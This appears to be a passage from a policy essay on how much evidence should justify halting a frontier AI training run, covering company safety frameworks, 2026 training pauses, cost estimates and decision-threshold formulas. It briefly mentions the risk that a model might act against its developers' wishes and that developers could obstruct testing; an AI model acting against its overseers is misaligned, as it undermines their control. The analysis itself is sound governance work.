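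Google DeepMind's framework left more to the company's discretion. It tied its critical capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define that phrase. For the danger that a model might act against its developers' wishes, it called the levels exploratory and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk.

No company in the study specified both a severity of harm and a probability. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But its wording would fit a 1% chance of such harm as well as a 30% chance, at any level of confidence in the estimate.

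The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks also took other developers' actions into account. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor already had an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, its own model would add little risk, and it might then lower its requirements. In error-cost terms, a competitor's model reduces the harm of missing a dangerous capability and so raises the standard of proof for halting training. This reasoning is correct for one company considered alone, but if every company follows it, one careless developer can weaken everyone's standards.

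These scores describe the policies of 2025. Anthropic has since removed the commitment to pause that earned its 50%. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach. In August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and release.

The written promises were a poor guide to what happened in 2026. Anthropic paused training about six months after withdrawing its promise to do so. OpenAI had promised to halt for models at the Critical level, but it stopped some work while still unsure whether Astra was Critical. Other promises went unkept. According to the study, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but a violation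 would be hard to prove if the company had promised only that it "may" do something.

### Judging oneself and judging a state

OpenAI designed most of the tests of Astra, interpreted the results and chose the consequences. An international body that ordered a government to stop a training run would probably know less about the model than OpenAI knew about Astra, and the government would have a strong incentive to dispute the finding. None of the 2026 pauses shows whether a standard of proof would hold up in that kind of dispute.

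"Cannot rule out" is also more credible when a developer says it about its own model. OpenAI had to delay its own work as a result, so it had little reason to exaggerate. For the same reason, courts often give extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest. An American inspector who said the same about a Chinese model would be delaying a rival, and the Chinese government could not easily tell whether the doubt was sincere. An international agreement that used this standard would need to specify which tests count and what results would remove the doubt.

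The companies also had non-technical motives. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public. Nolan describes them as competing to look more attentive to safety without falling behind. A company in that position might pause on weak evidence partly because a pause looks responsible, while governments would face different pressures.

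Outsiders also see only the pauses that companies choose to disclose. If a developer wrongly ruled out a capability, the mistake might go unnoticed for months. The Astra pause was justified in the sense that OpenAI later concluded the capability was there, but one correct result is very little evidence of how often a company misses a capability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

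Independent evaluators inside the companies could reduce this problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and he wants the law to require such evaluators. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The evaluators could tell the public whether they shared that belief, if the company let them publish. In the SaferAI study, all twelve companies scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

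### OpenAI's November proposal

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that all leading developers keep superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within shared limits that can rise over time. Downes (2026) quotes their second principle, that passing each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This puts the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody knows whether the safeguards are good enough, the developer has to stay below the threshold.

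OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Like the cap on computation in the MIRI draft treaty, a perplexity limit would leave little room for argument about whether a model had crossed it.

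Perplexity is only indirectly related to danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out cyberattacks without making it better at predicting text, and most of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 concerned reinforcement learning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore pose very different risks. Evaluators could use a perplexity limit to decide when to look more closely, but they would still need to test for particular capabilities.

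The harder question would be whether the safeguards were sufficient. Suppose reviewers think this is 85% likely. The developer could proceed if "demonstrating" means clear and convincing evidence, taken as 75%, but not if it means 90%. OpenAI did not say which standard it meant. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that OpenAI also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes thought the proposal amounted to having no limits. That seems too harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safety could stop a run even without a numerical limit, but the duty has little force while each company judges its own compliance.

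OpenAI has acknowledged that demonstrating safety would be difficult. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because it is hard to predict how new abilities will emerge in AI models. If an agreement demanded the standard of proof used in aviation now, probably no developer could pass the first threshold.

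## What does a needless halt cost, and what does a missed capability cost?

A developer that halts a training run needlessly can keep selling its existing models, but some of its chips stand idle and its next model comes later. Competitors may overtake it, and the public waits longer for whatever the new model makes possible. Company accounts give a fair idea of the cost to the developer. The harm to everyone else is much harder to estimate, and so is the harm from missing a dangerous capability.

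### The cost to the developer

Anthropic published detailed accounts this autumn because it was preparing to go public. Its computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of revenue, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. At that rate, two weeks would cost about $1.5 billion and six months would cost $19.8 billion.

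A training halt would idle the chips used for training but not those that serve customers. If training uses half the computing, which is only an assumption, the idle half would be worth about $0.75 billion over two weeks and $9.9 billion over six months. These figures will soon be too low. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $69.8 billion of computing payments by the end of September 2027. Half of six months' worth of those payments is $17.5 billion.

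Anthropic would owe most of this money whether or not it trained models, so the real loss is the work the chips would have done. The computing bill is a low estimate of that loss, because a company normally rents chips only if it expects the work to be worth more than the rent.

Counting delayed revenue gives a higher estimate. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.555 billion in the second quarter to $16.956 billion in the third. Suppose revenue would otherwise keep rising by $5.4 billion every quarter, and that a halt stops this growth for as long as the halt lasts. After a two-week halt, each quarter's revenue would be lower by two weeks of growth, which is $5.4 billion × 14/92, or $0.82 billion, for a total of $3.3 billion over a year. A six-month halt would cost $5.4 billion in its first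 quarter and $10.8 billion in each of the next three, or $37.8 billion over the year.

| Measure of Anthropic's loss | Two weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of computing costs, at the third-quarter rate | $0.75 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Half of committed computing payments, at the rate for the year to September 2027 | $1.3 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Revenue lost in the year after the halt begins | $3.3 billion | $37.8 billion |

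The rows are alternative estimates, and adding them would count the same loss twice, because the idle chips would have helped to earn the delayed revenue. The last row is probably too high, because Anthropic's revenue also grows when more customers start using existing models, and because revenue is not profit.

A long halt also gives a company time to cut its costs. Anthropic bought $5 billion of its third-quarter computing under short-term commitments, at a higher price than its long-term supply, and it could let some of those commitments lapse during a six-month halt. It could also afford to wait. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

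OpenAI has less financial room for a halt. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on track to use up another $40 billion next year. OpenAI would spend much of that with or without a halt, but it may need investors to keep funding it, and a long halt could put them off. For Anthropic too, investors' reactions could matter more than idle chips. MarketWatch reports that one analyst would cut his valuation of Anthropic by $150 billion if its computing costs passed a certain level and revenue failed to keep up.

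### One firm's pause and a pause that binds all

If Anthropic halts alone and a tenth of its customers leave for OpenAI, Anthropic loses about $1.7 billion of revenue a quarter. OpenAI gains roughly the same amount, and the customers lose only the difference between the two products. The halt therefore costs Anthropic much more than it costs society as a whole.

A firm that halts alone may also fall behind permanently. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by using AI to build better AI. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the industry's leader is only a few months ahead. By his estimate, a two-week pause would use up part of that lead and a six-month pause could use up all of it.

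A pause that binds all developers removes the danger that a halted firm will be overtaken by its rivals. Each firm loses less, but society loses more because no other company supplies the model that the halted one would have built. The social loss from leaving $10 billion of computing idle can therefore be small or very large, depending on whether other developers also halt.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones puts American output at about $85,000 a person, which comes to roughly $29 trillion in total. Suppose new AI models add one percentage point to annual growth, and a binding halt stops that contribution for six months. Output would be half a percent lower than without the halt, a loss of about $145 billion a year until the economy caught up. If AI would instead have raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, a six-month halt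 would cost 4% of output, or almost $1.2 trillion a year. Both figures are on the high side, because businesses would keep finding uses for existing models during the halt.

Delaying medical advances could do even more harm. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and hopes that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. If a halt delayed a technology that would prevent all of them, about 2.4 million people would die during a two-week delay and 31 million during a six-month delay. But most training runs could be halted without delaying such a technology. If a halt has a 1% chance of delaying it by the halt's full length, the expected loss is about 24,000 lives for two weeks and 310,000 for six months. The chance is smaller if only one firm pauses, because a rival would probably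 make the same discovery at about the same time.

### The expected loss from a missed capability

A model with a dangerous capability may never hurt anyone. The developer may guard it well, or the people who want to misuse it may fail. To estimate the expected loss from missing the capability, we multiply three numbers:

expected loss = chance that the capability leads to disaster × damage × share of that risk a halt would remove

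Covid-19 gives a rough figure for the damage. It killed 1.3 million people in the United States, and Jones notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. A disaster on that scale would therefore do about $13 trillion of damage. However, the $10 million is meant for an average American of about 40, and most people who died of Covid were much older.

Suppose a model that can help with biological weapons has a 1% chance of leading to such a disaster if its training continues, for an expected damage of $130 billion. If one developer halts while its rivals are close to the same capability, the halt might remove only 5% of the risk, so the expected loss from missing the capability is $6.5 billion. If every developer halts, that might remove 60% of the risk, and the expected loss from missing the capability is $78 billion. A halt that binds every developer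 protects society more when it is justified, but it also costs more when it is needless.

The net harm of missing the capability is the expected loss minus the cost of the halt that would have prevented it.

The 1% is the least supported of these numbers. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. That estimate covers all the AI systems anyone may ever build, so using it in the formula for a single training run would be a mistake. Nobody has comparable data on how often a single capability leads to disaster.

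How much of the risk a halt removes depends on what people do with the time. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk of a catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. At 20% a year, a six-month halt removes 11% of the risk and a two-week halt removes less than 1%. At 90% a year, the same halts remove 68% and 8%. Fixing a known fault can be faster, as when OpenAI tightened its security during its September pause.

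A halt can also make matters worse. One danger Bostrom lists is that development moves to less careful companies or countries. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. In either case, the share of risk removed could be zero or negative.

### Jones on spending to reduce the risk

Jones starts from the response to Covid, in which Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He then considers a 1% risk of extinction from AI over the next decade or so. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person.

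His model has the same three parts as the expected loss. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, spending can eliminate at most half of it, and a life is worth about 120 times a year's consumption, adjusted for the ten years before the danger arrives. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.6, so people should be willing to give up about 60% of one year's output to eliminate half the risk.

The amount worth spending also depends on how well the money works. Jones assumes that a full year's output would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

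| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The value of future people equals twice that of everyone alive | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Similarly, a halt that removes hardly any risk is not worthwhile, even if the possible disaster is enormous.

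The valuation carries over to halts fairly easily. A halt that reduced everyone's chance of dying by one in 10,000 would be worth $1,000 a person, or about $340 billion for the United States. That is far more than a six-month halt would cost Anthropic and more than the $145 billion of output lost in a year, but less than the $1.2 trillion lost by delaying AI that raises growth to 10%.

Jones did not have to make that last comparison, because he assumed that AI development goes ahead and that the spending does not slow it. His earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), weighs the benefits against the risk directly, by considering what risk of killing everyone would be worth accepting for growth of 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, even great wealth does little to make up for a risk of death. But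 Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates, because people would be accepting one risk of death to reduce another.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom builds his whole argument on that possibility. He compares the development of superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when:

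(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, and a halt only postpones the launch. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but about 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. The delay that gives the greatest life expectancy is:

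t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk if the launch happens now, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀, which is 2.5%, and m₁, which is about 0.07%. If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 5% a year | Risk falls by 20% a year | Risk falls by 90% a year |
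|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 1.7 years |

If research is slow, waiting may achieve too little to justify the deaths, and if it is very fast, a short wait achieves most of what a longer one would.

Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future favours a longer delay, because it reduces the value of living for centuries, while expecting a much better life after the launch favours a shorter one. Old or ill people lose more by waiting than young, healthy people, so giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch.

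Bostrom argues that the timing of a pause matters, because he expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers can study a finished system instead of its predecessors. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A halt would gain little from this faster research early in training, and more once inspectors have a nearly finished model to test. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors to check that the biggest computing centres were idle.

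### Whose lives count

Bostrom and Jones reach very different conclusions even though both mainly count people who are alive now. In Jones's 2025 analysis, a catastrophe takes away the roughly 40 years that an average American has left, and reducing the risk costs only money. In Bostrom's, it takes away a chance of living 1,400 years, but so does dying of old age before the launch, and more people die that way with every year of waiting. Someone who doubts that AI will soon stop ageing should find Jones's way of counting more useful for a halt agreement. That doubt is reasonable for most training runs, since the model may be a better programmer or chemist without being close to superintelligence.

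Counting future people changes the answer much more. People who die during the wait are a loss to the present generation, but later generations can still be born unless humanity goes extinct or nearly so. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) therefore weighs the risk from AI against the risk of existential catastrophe from other causes. Waiting makes sense as long as each year of delay reduces the risk from AI by more than that year's background risk.

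Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% background risk of extinction each year, launching AI now carries a 20% risk, and research reduces the AI risk by 20% a year. The best delay is then about 17 years, which leaves a risk of under 0.5% at launch. With the same figures for AI, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 3.2 years and a remaining risk of almost 10%. The results differ only because Bostrom's formula uses the 2.5% of people who die each year instead of the 0.1% chance of extinction. Even so, Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and worried that people who cared only about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

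The mathematician Olle Häggström sharply criticised Bostrom's decision to leave future people out, partly because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make philosophers care about them. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) also objects that the model maximises years of good life instead of what people want. He suspects that most people would find the offer of a 1,000-year life absurd if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble for humanity without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom does not discuss.

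In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but thought it could be part of a better one. This answers the charge that he has forgotten future generations, but not the objection about consent. Even if everyone agreed to ignore future people, some people alive now would be risking their lives for a benefit they had not asked for.

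A government may not need to decide how much weight to give future people before it joins a halt agreement. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, warn that giving them full weight would justify reducing the risk of existential catastrophe even if this required extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and that democratic governments can't base policy on this. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which values the lives of present citizens, already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. For a halt agreement, the same approach would give equal weight to deaths that a disaster could cause and deaths that a delay in medicine could cause.

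## How low a threshold do those costs imply for a training halt?

A halt costs a developer about as much when its model is harmless as when it is dangerous. This simplifies the four-outcome formula to a fraction with four inputs:

- C is the cost of the halt.
- q is the chance that a missed capability leads to disaster.
- e is the share of that risk that the halt removes.
- D is the damage a disaster would do.

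### The formula for a halt

Continuing a run causes no loss if the model is harmless and an expected loss of q × D if it has the dangerous capability. Halting the run causes a loss of C in either case, and if the model is dangerous, halting removes only part of the risk.

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The run stops** | −C − q × (1 − e) × D | −C |
| **The run continues** | −q × D | 0 |

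For a harmless model, continuing is better than halting by C. For a dangerous model, halting is better than continuing by q × e × D − C. The threshold is the first of these differences divided by the sum of both, and C cancels out of the sum:

p* = C / [C + (q × e × D − C)] = C / (q × e × D)

Inspectors should therefore halt a run once the probability that the model has the dangerous capability exceeds the cost of halting divided by the damage a halt would be expected to prevent if the model has it.

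Weather forecasters use the same rule. In an example from *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson), a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so people should take it when the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds 10%. The medical version is even closer to a training halt, because side effects, like the cost of a halt, occur whether or not the danger is real. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) calculates the threshold for treatment by dividing the treatment's harm by its effectiveness multiplied by the harm of the disease.

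If a halt trigger is based on the probability of a catastrophe instead of the probability of the capability, the estimate already includes q, so the threshold becomes C / (e × D). Djulbegovic and colleagues give a similar warning about diseases that doctors define by the event they want to prevent, such as a second blood clot.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a halt costs $3 billion, roughly the revenue Anthropic might lose from a two-week stop. Suppose also that a missed capability has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage, and that a halt removes half of that risk. If the model is dangerous, halting prevents 1% × 50% × $10 trillion, or $50 billion, of expected damage. A halt is therefore worth its cost when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 3/50, or 6%.

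| Change from the example | Cost of the halt | Expected damage prevented if the model is dangerous | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | $50 billion | 6% |
| q is 0.1% | $3 billion | $5 billion | 60% |
| e is 5% | $3 billion | $5 billion | 60% |
| q is 0.1% and e is 5% | $3 billion | $0.5 billion | 600% |
| D is $100 trillion but e is 0.5% | $3 billion | $5 billion | 60% |
| A long halt costs $40 billion and removes no more risk | $40 billion | $50 billion | 80% |

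The example therefore supports a standard close to reasonable suspicion, but a tenfold change in one uncertain input raises the threshold above the balance of probabilities. Large damage lowers the threshold only if halting removes enough of the risk. In the fifth row, the disaster is ten times worse than in the first, but the threshold is ten times higher because the halt removes so little of the risk.

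A threshold above 100% means the halt isn't worth its cost even if the capability is certain. With q at 0.1% and e at 5%, developers would spend $3 billion to prevent $0.5 billion of expected damage. Better evidence can't change that, so inspectors would need a cheaper measure or one that removes more of the risk.

The two-error formula can hide this problem because it leaves out the cost of acting correctly, as it does with preventive detention. If a needless halt costs $40 billion and a missed capability costs $50 billion, the formula gives a threshold of 40/90, or 44%, instead of 80%. Its threshold can never exceed 100%, so using it would lead to some halts that do more harm than good.

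In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, Kaplow (2013) applies the same comparison to licences and other decisions about future conduct. He notes that refusing a licence for a nuclear power plant may be right even if the probability of disaster is small. But if a needless ban would do 100 times as much harm as a justified one would do good, a regulator should allow an activity even when fairly strong evidence indicates that it is probably harmful.

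When q is uncertain, inspectors should calculate the threshold from the average value of q, because the expected damage is proportional to q. This gives a lower threshold than averaging the thresholds for each possible value. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, which give thresholds of 60% and 0.6% respectively. Those thresholds average about 30%, but the average q is 5.05%, which gives a threshold of about 1.2%. Most of the case for halting in this example comes from the possibility that q is high, so whoever proposes the 10% figure should have to defend it.

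The formula gives a higher threshold for a long halt that binds every developer. The last section put the cost of a six-month halt at about $145 billion a year in lost output, if new models add one percentage point to growth. Suppose the halt removes 60% of the risk and the economy takes a year to catch up. With q and D as in the example, the halt would prevent $60 billion of expected damage and the threshold would be 242%. Even if the capability were certain, the halt would be worthwhile only if q were above 2.4%.

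### Short and long halts

The example assumes that two weeks is enough to remove half the risk. That is plausible if the developer has found a specific fault it can fix, such as weak network security, but much less plausible if the developer is waiting for general progress in safety research. The table below compares the two cases, using the annual rates of progress from the last section and the same values of q and D.

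| What reduces the risk | Two-week halt, $3 billion | Six-month halt, $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A repair that takes two weeks and removes half the risk | 6% | 80% |
| Research that reduces the risk by 90% a year | 36% | 58% |
| Research that reduces the risk by 20% a year | 352% | 379% |

With slow research, neither halt is worthwhile. With fast research, the two-week halt has the lower threshold, but the six-month halt removes much more risk. If the capability is certain, the six-month halt has a net benefit of $28 billion and the two-week halt about $5 billion. Inspectors therefore can't choose between halts by threshold alone, because it only marks where a halt becomes better than continuing. In this case they should choose the two-week halt when the probability of the capability is between 36% and 62%, and the six-month halt above that.

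A halt can also make the danger worse. The economist Li Gan distinguishes the danger of creating a stronger model from the danger of keeping the current one in use. A pause stops the first but prolongs the second. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates the value of one more month of pause as:

value = m × A − w

Here m is the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model for another month. If the research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds danger.

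Gan applies this to an assumed 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts, with a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. A month of pause helps most at the start and does net harm after about month 16, because by then the current model is already dangerous and little danger is left to prevent. A developer that moves its chips from training to safety research during a pause learns about twice as fast, and a 12-month pause of this kind at the start reduces the risk from 75% to 15%.

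These results conflict with Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause late, but the disagreement depends on two assumptions. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what researchers learned early becomes obsolete, the best time to start the pause in Gan's scenario moves from the beginning to about month nine. Nobody has measured either quantity.

### The value of testing first

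A pause can also give inspectors time to find out whether the model is dangerous. Decision theorists measure the value of information by comparing the expected result of deciding after a test with the best expected result of deciding without it, so a test that couldn't change the decision has no value.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this into a rule for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If a disease is improbable enough, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is probable enough, the doctor should treat without testing. Between those two thresholds, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

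The same approach gives a two-stage rule for halts. Suppose a two-week pause costs $3 billion and is used only for testing. If the results justify it, inspectors can renew the pause for six weeks, at a further cost of $10 billion, while the developer makes repairs that remove half the risk. As before, the repairs prevent $50 billion of expected damage if the model has the dangerous capability. Renewal is therefore worthwhile if the probability that it does is above 10/50, or 20%.

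The test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If 100 runs each have a 20% chance of having the capability, the test will on average flag 18 of 20 dangerous models and 8 of 80 harmless ones, so inspectors will renew 26 pauses.

| Policy for the 100 runs | Cost of halts | Expected damage prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let them all continue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt them all for eight weeks | $1,300 billion | $1,000 billion | −$300 billion |
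| Pause them all for two weeks and renew only for flagged models | $560 billion | $900 billion | $340 billion |

A 20% chance that a model is dangerous is too low to justify an eight-week halt but high enough to justify a two-week pause. A model that the test flags has a 69% chance of being dangerous, well above the 20% needed to renew the pause, while a model that passes has less than a 3% chance. Each run of the test is worth $6.4 billion, more than the $3 billion cost of the pause.

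With these figures, inspectors should pause and test when the initial probability is between 11% and 69%. Below 11%, the test would find too few dangerous models to pay for the pauses. Above 69%, even a model that passed would have more than a 20% chance of being dangerous, so inspectors should order the full eight weeks whatever the test shows. The range gets narrower as the test gets worse:

| Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Initial probability at which to pause and test |
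|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 11% to 69% |
| 75% | 25% | 17% to 43% |
| 60% | 40% | 25% to 27% |
| 50% | 50% | Never |

In the last row, the test is no better than chance, so pausing to run it wastes $3 billion. The only sensible choices are then to continue or to halt for the full eight weeks, and halting is worthwhile above a threshold of 26%. A pause too short for a proper test wastes money for the same reason.

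The table uses tests with only two results, but most evaluations produce a score. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that treating a score as pass or fail makes testing look less useful than it is, because the best pass mark depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Inspectors who could adjust the pass mark would therefore find testing worthwhile over a wider range of prior probabilities.

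Under this rule, training may continue on one model but pause on another that is less likely to be dangerous. A model with a 12% chance of having the capability should be paused if the good test in the first row is available, while a model with a 24% chance should continue if the only available test is the poor one in the third row. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, found the same pattern in courts and agencies that decide whether to drop a case or keep investigating. The best rule at an early stage has no fixed level of evidence, because it also depends on what further investigation would cost and reveal. Kaplow concludes that such a rule differs in kind from the rule for a final judgment.

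This is awkward for a treaty because a developer could avoid pauses by making its models hard to test. Drafters could remove that incentive by presuming that a model would fail any test its developer obstructed.

### Testing without a pause

The calculation so far assumes that inspectors can't test the model while training continues, but they can often test a saved copy. Computing for an investigation can also be cheap compared with a halt. Outside experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Even the higher figure is 1/200 of the cost of the $3 billion pause in the example.

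If inspectors can run the test whether or not training is paused, the pause's only benefit is the harm it prevents during the test. The halt formula still applies, with e as the share of the risk that would arise in those two weeks. The threshold is 6% if that share is half, 30% if it is a tenth, and 300% if it is a hundredth. No probability can reach 300%, so in the last case inspectors should let training continue while they test.

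The share is probably small early in a run, when the model is weak and nobody uses it. It is larger near the end, especially if the developer's staff are about to start using the model or it can already act on outside systems during training. The developer can also separate the two kinds of work. In August, OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to learn how the model behaved.

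Another advantage of a pause is that inspectors can reverse it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of dangerous technologies, describes restraint now as preserving the option to stop later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. Brooks (2023) similarly argues that a court deciding on a preliminary order should consider which order would leave it with better choices later, because it will reconsider the case. This reasoning favours a pause when continuing would produce something irreversible, such as a finished model that thieves could copy, but favours continuing if a pause would make the developer lose its lead permanently.

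### Testing in sequence

Inspectors don't have to fix the number of tests in advance. They can check results as they arrive and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the theory and published it as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) explains that the investigator first chooses an acceptable risk of each kind of mistake, then collects cases until the evidence supports one of the two actions.

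Suppose a dangerous model succeeds at 40% of a set of hard tasks and a harmless one at 10%. Each success then multiplies the odds of danger by 40/10, or 4, and each failure multiplies them by 60/90, or 2/3. If inspectors using Wald's method accept a 10% risk of each mistake, they stop testing once the combined likelihood ratio reaches 9 or falls to 1/9.

Two successes in a row give a ratio of 16, which is enough to flag the model. Six failures in a row give a ratio of about 0.09, which is enough to clear it. Mixed results take longer. On average, inspectors need about seven tasks to decide on a dangerous model and nine for a harmless one, whereas a fixed test with similar error rates needs 15. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

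The saving matters when each day of testing costs $200 million. But inspectors can multiply the likelihood ratios in this way only if the results are independent. Six failures that all come from poor prompting provide little more evidence than one.

Another problem is that checking the results repeatedly raises the false-alarm rate. For an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, looking at the accumulating data five times and stopping at the first alarm raises the rate to about 14%. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. At each check, the researcher calculates the probability that the full test would give a positive result if the remaining data came from a harmless case, and stops if that probability is high enough.

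Researchers have begun to use such methods on AI models. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adapts the statistician Stuart Pocock's 1977 method, which applies the same stricter limit at every check. With five checks, each has a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%, which keeps the overall rate at 5%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make AI evaluation cheaper, finds that sequential methods help mainly by concentrating testing where it can still change the result. It also notes that stopping early is reliable only with a valid stopping rule.

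A halt agreement would need such a rule because every renewal gives inspectors another chance to find something alarming. Inspectors could also avoid this problem by keeping one running probability that includes every result, favourable or not. They should not be free to ignore four clean tests and renew the halt because of an alarming fifth.

### Renewing a pause

In the two-stage example, inspectors can start a pause when the probability is above 11% but need more than 20% to renew it. A second renewal should require still more, because the first one has already removed the easiest part of the risk. If every six-week renewal costs $10 billion and halves the remaining risk, the thresholds are:

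| Renewal | Expected damage prevented if the model is dangerous | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First | $50 billion | 20% |
| Second | $25 billion | 40% |
| Third | $12.5 billion | 80% |
| Fourth | $6.25 billion | 160% |

The flagged model with a 69% chance of being dangerous would receive two renewals, for a total of 14 weeks. A third would require more evidence, and a fourth would not be worthwhile even with proof that the model was dangerous. If inspectors claimed the full $50 billion benefit at every renewal, the threshold would be 20% each time, and they might never let the run restart.

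The doubling comes from assuming that each renewal halves the risk. If a much better way to repair the model emerged in the first six weeks, the second renewal could be worth more than the first. In general, inspectors should justify each renewal by what it will add, without counting the benefits of earlier ones or the money already spent.

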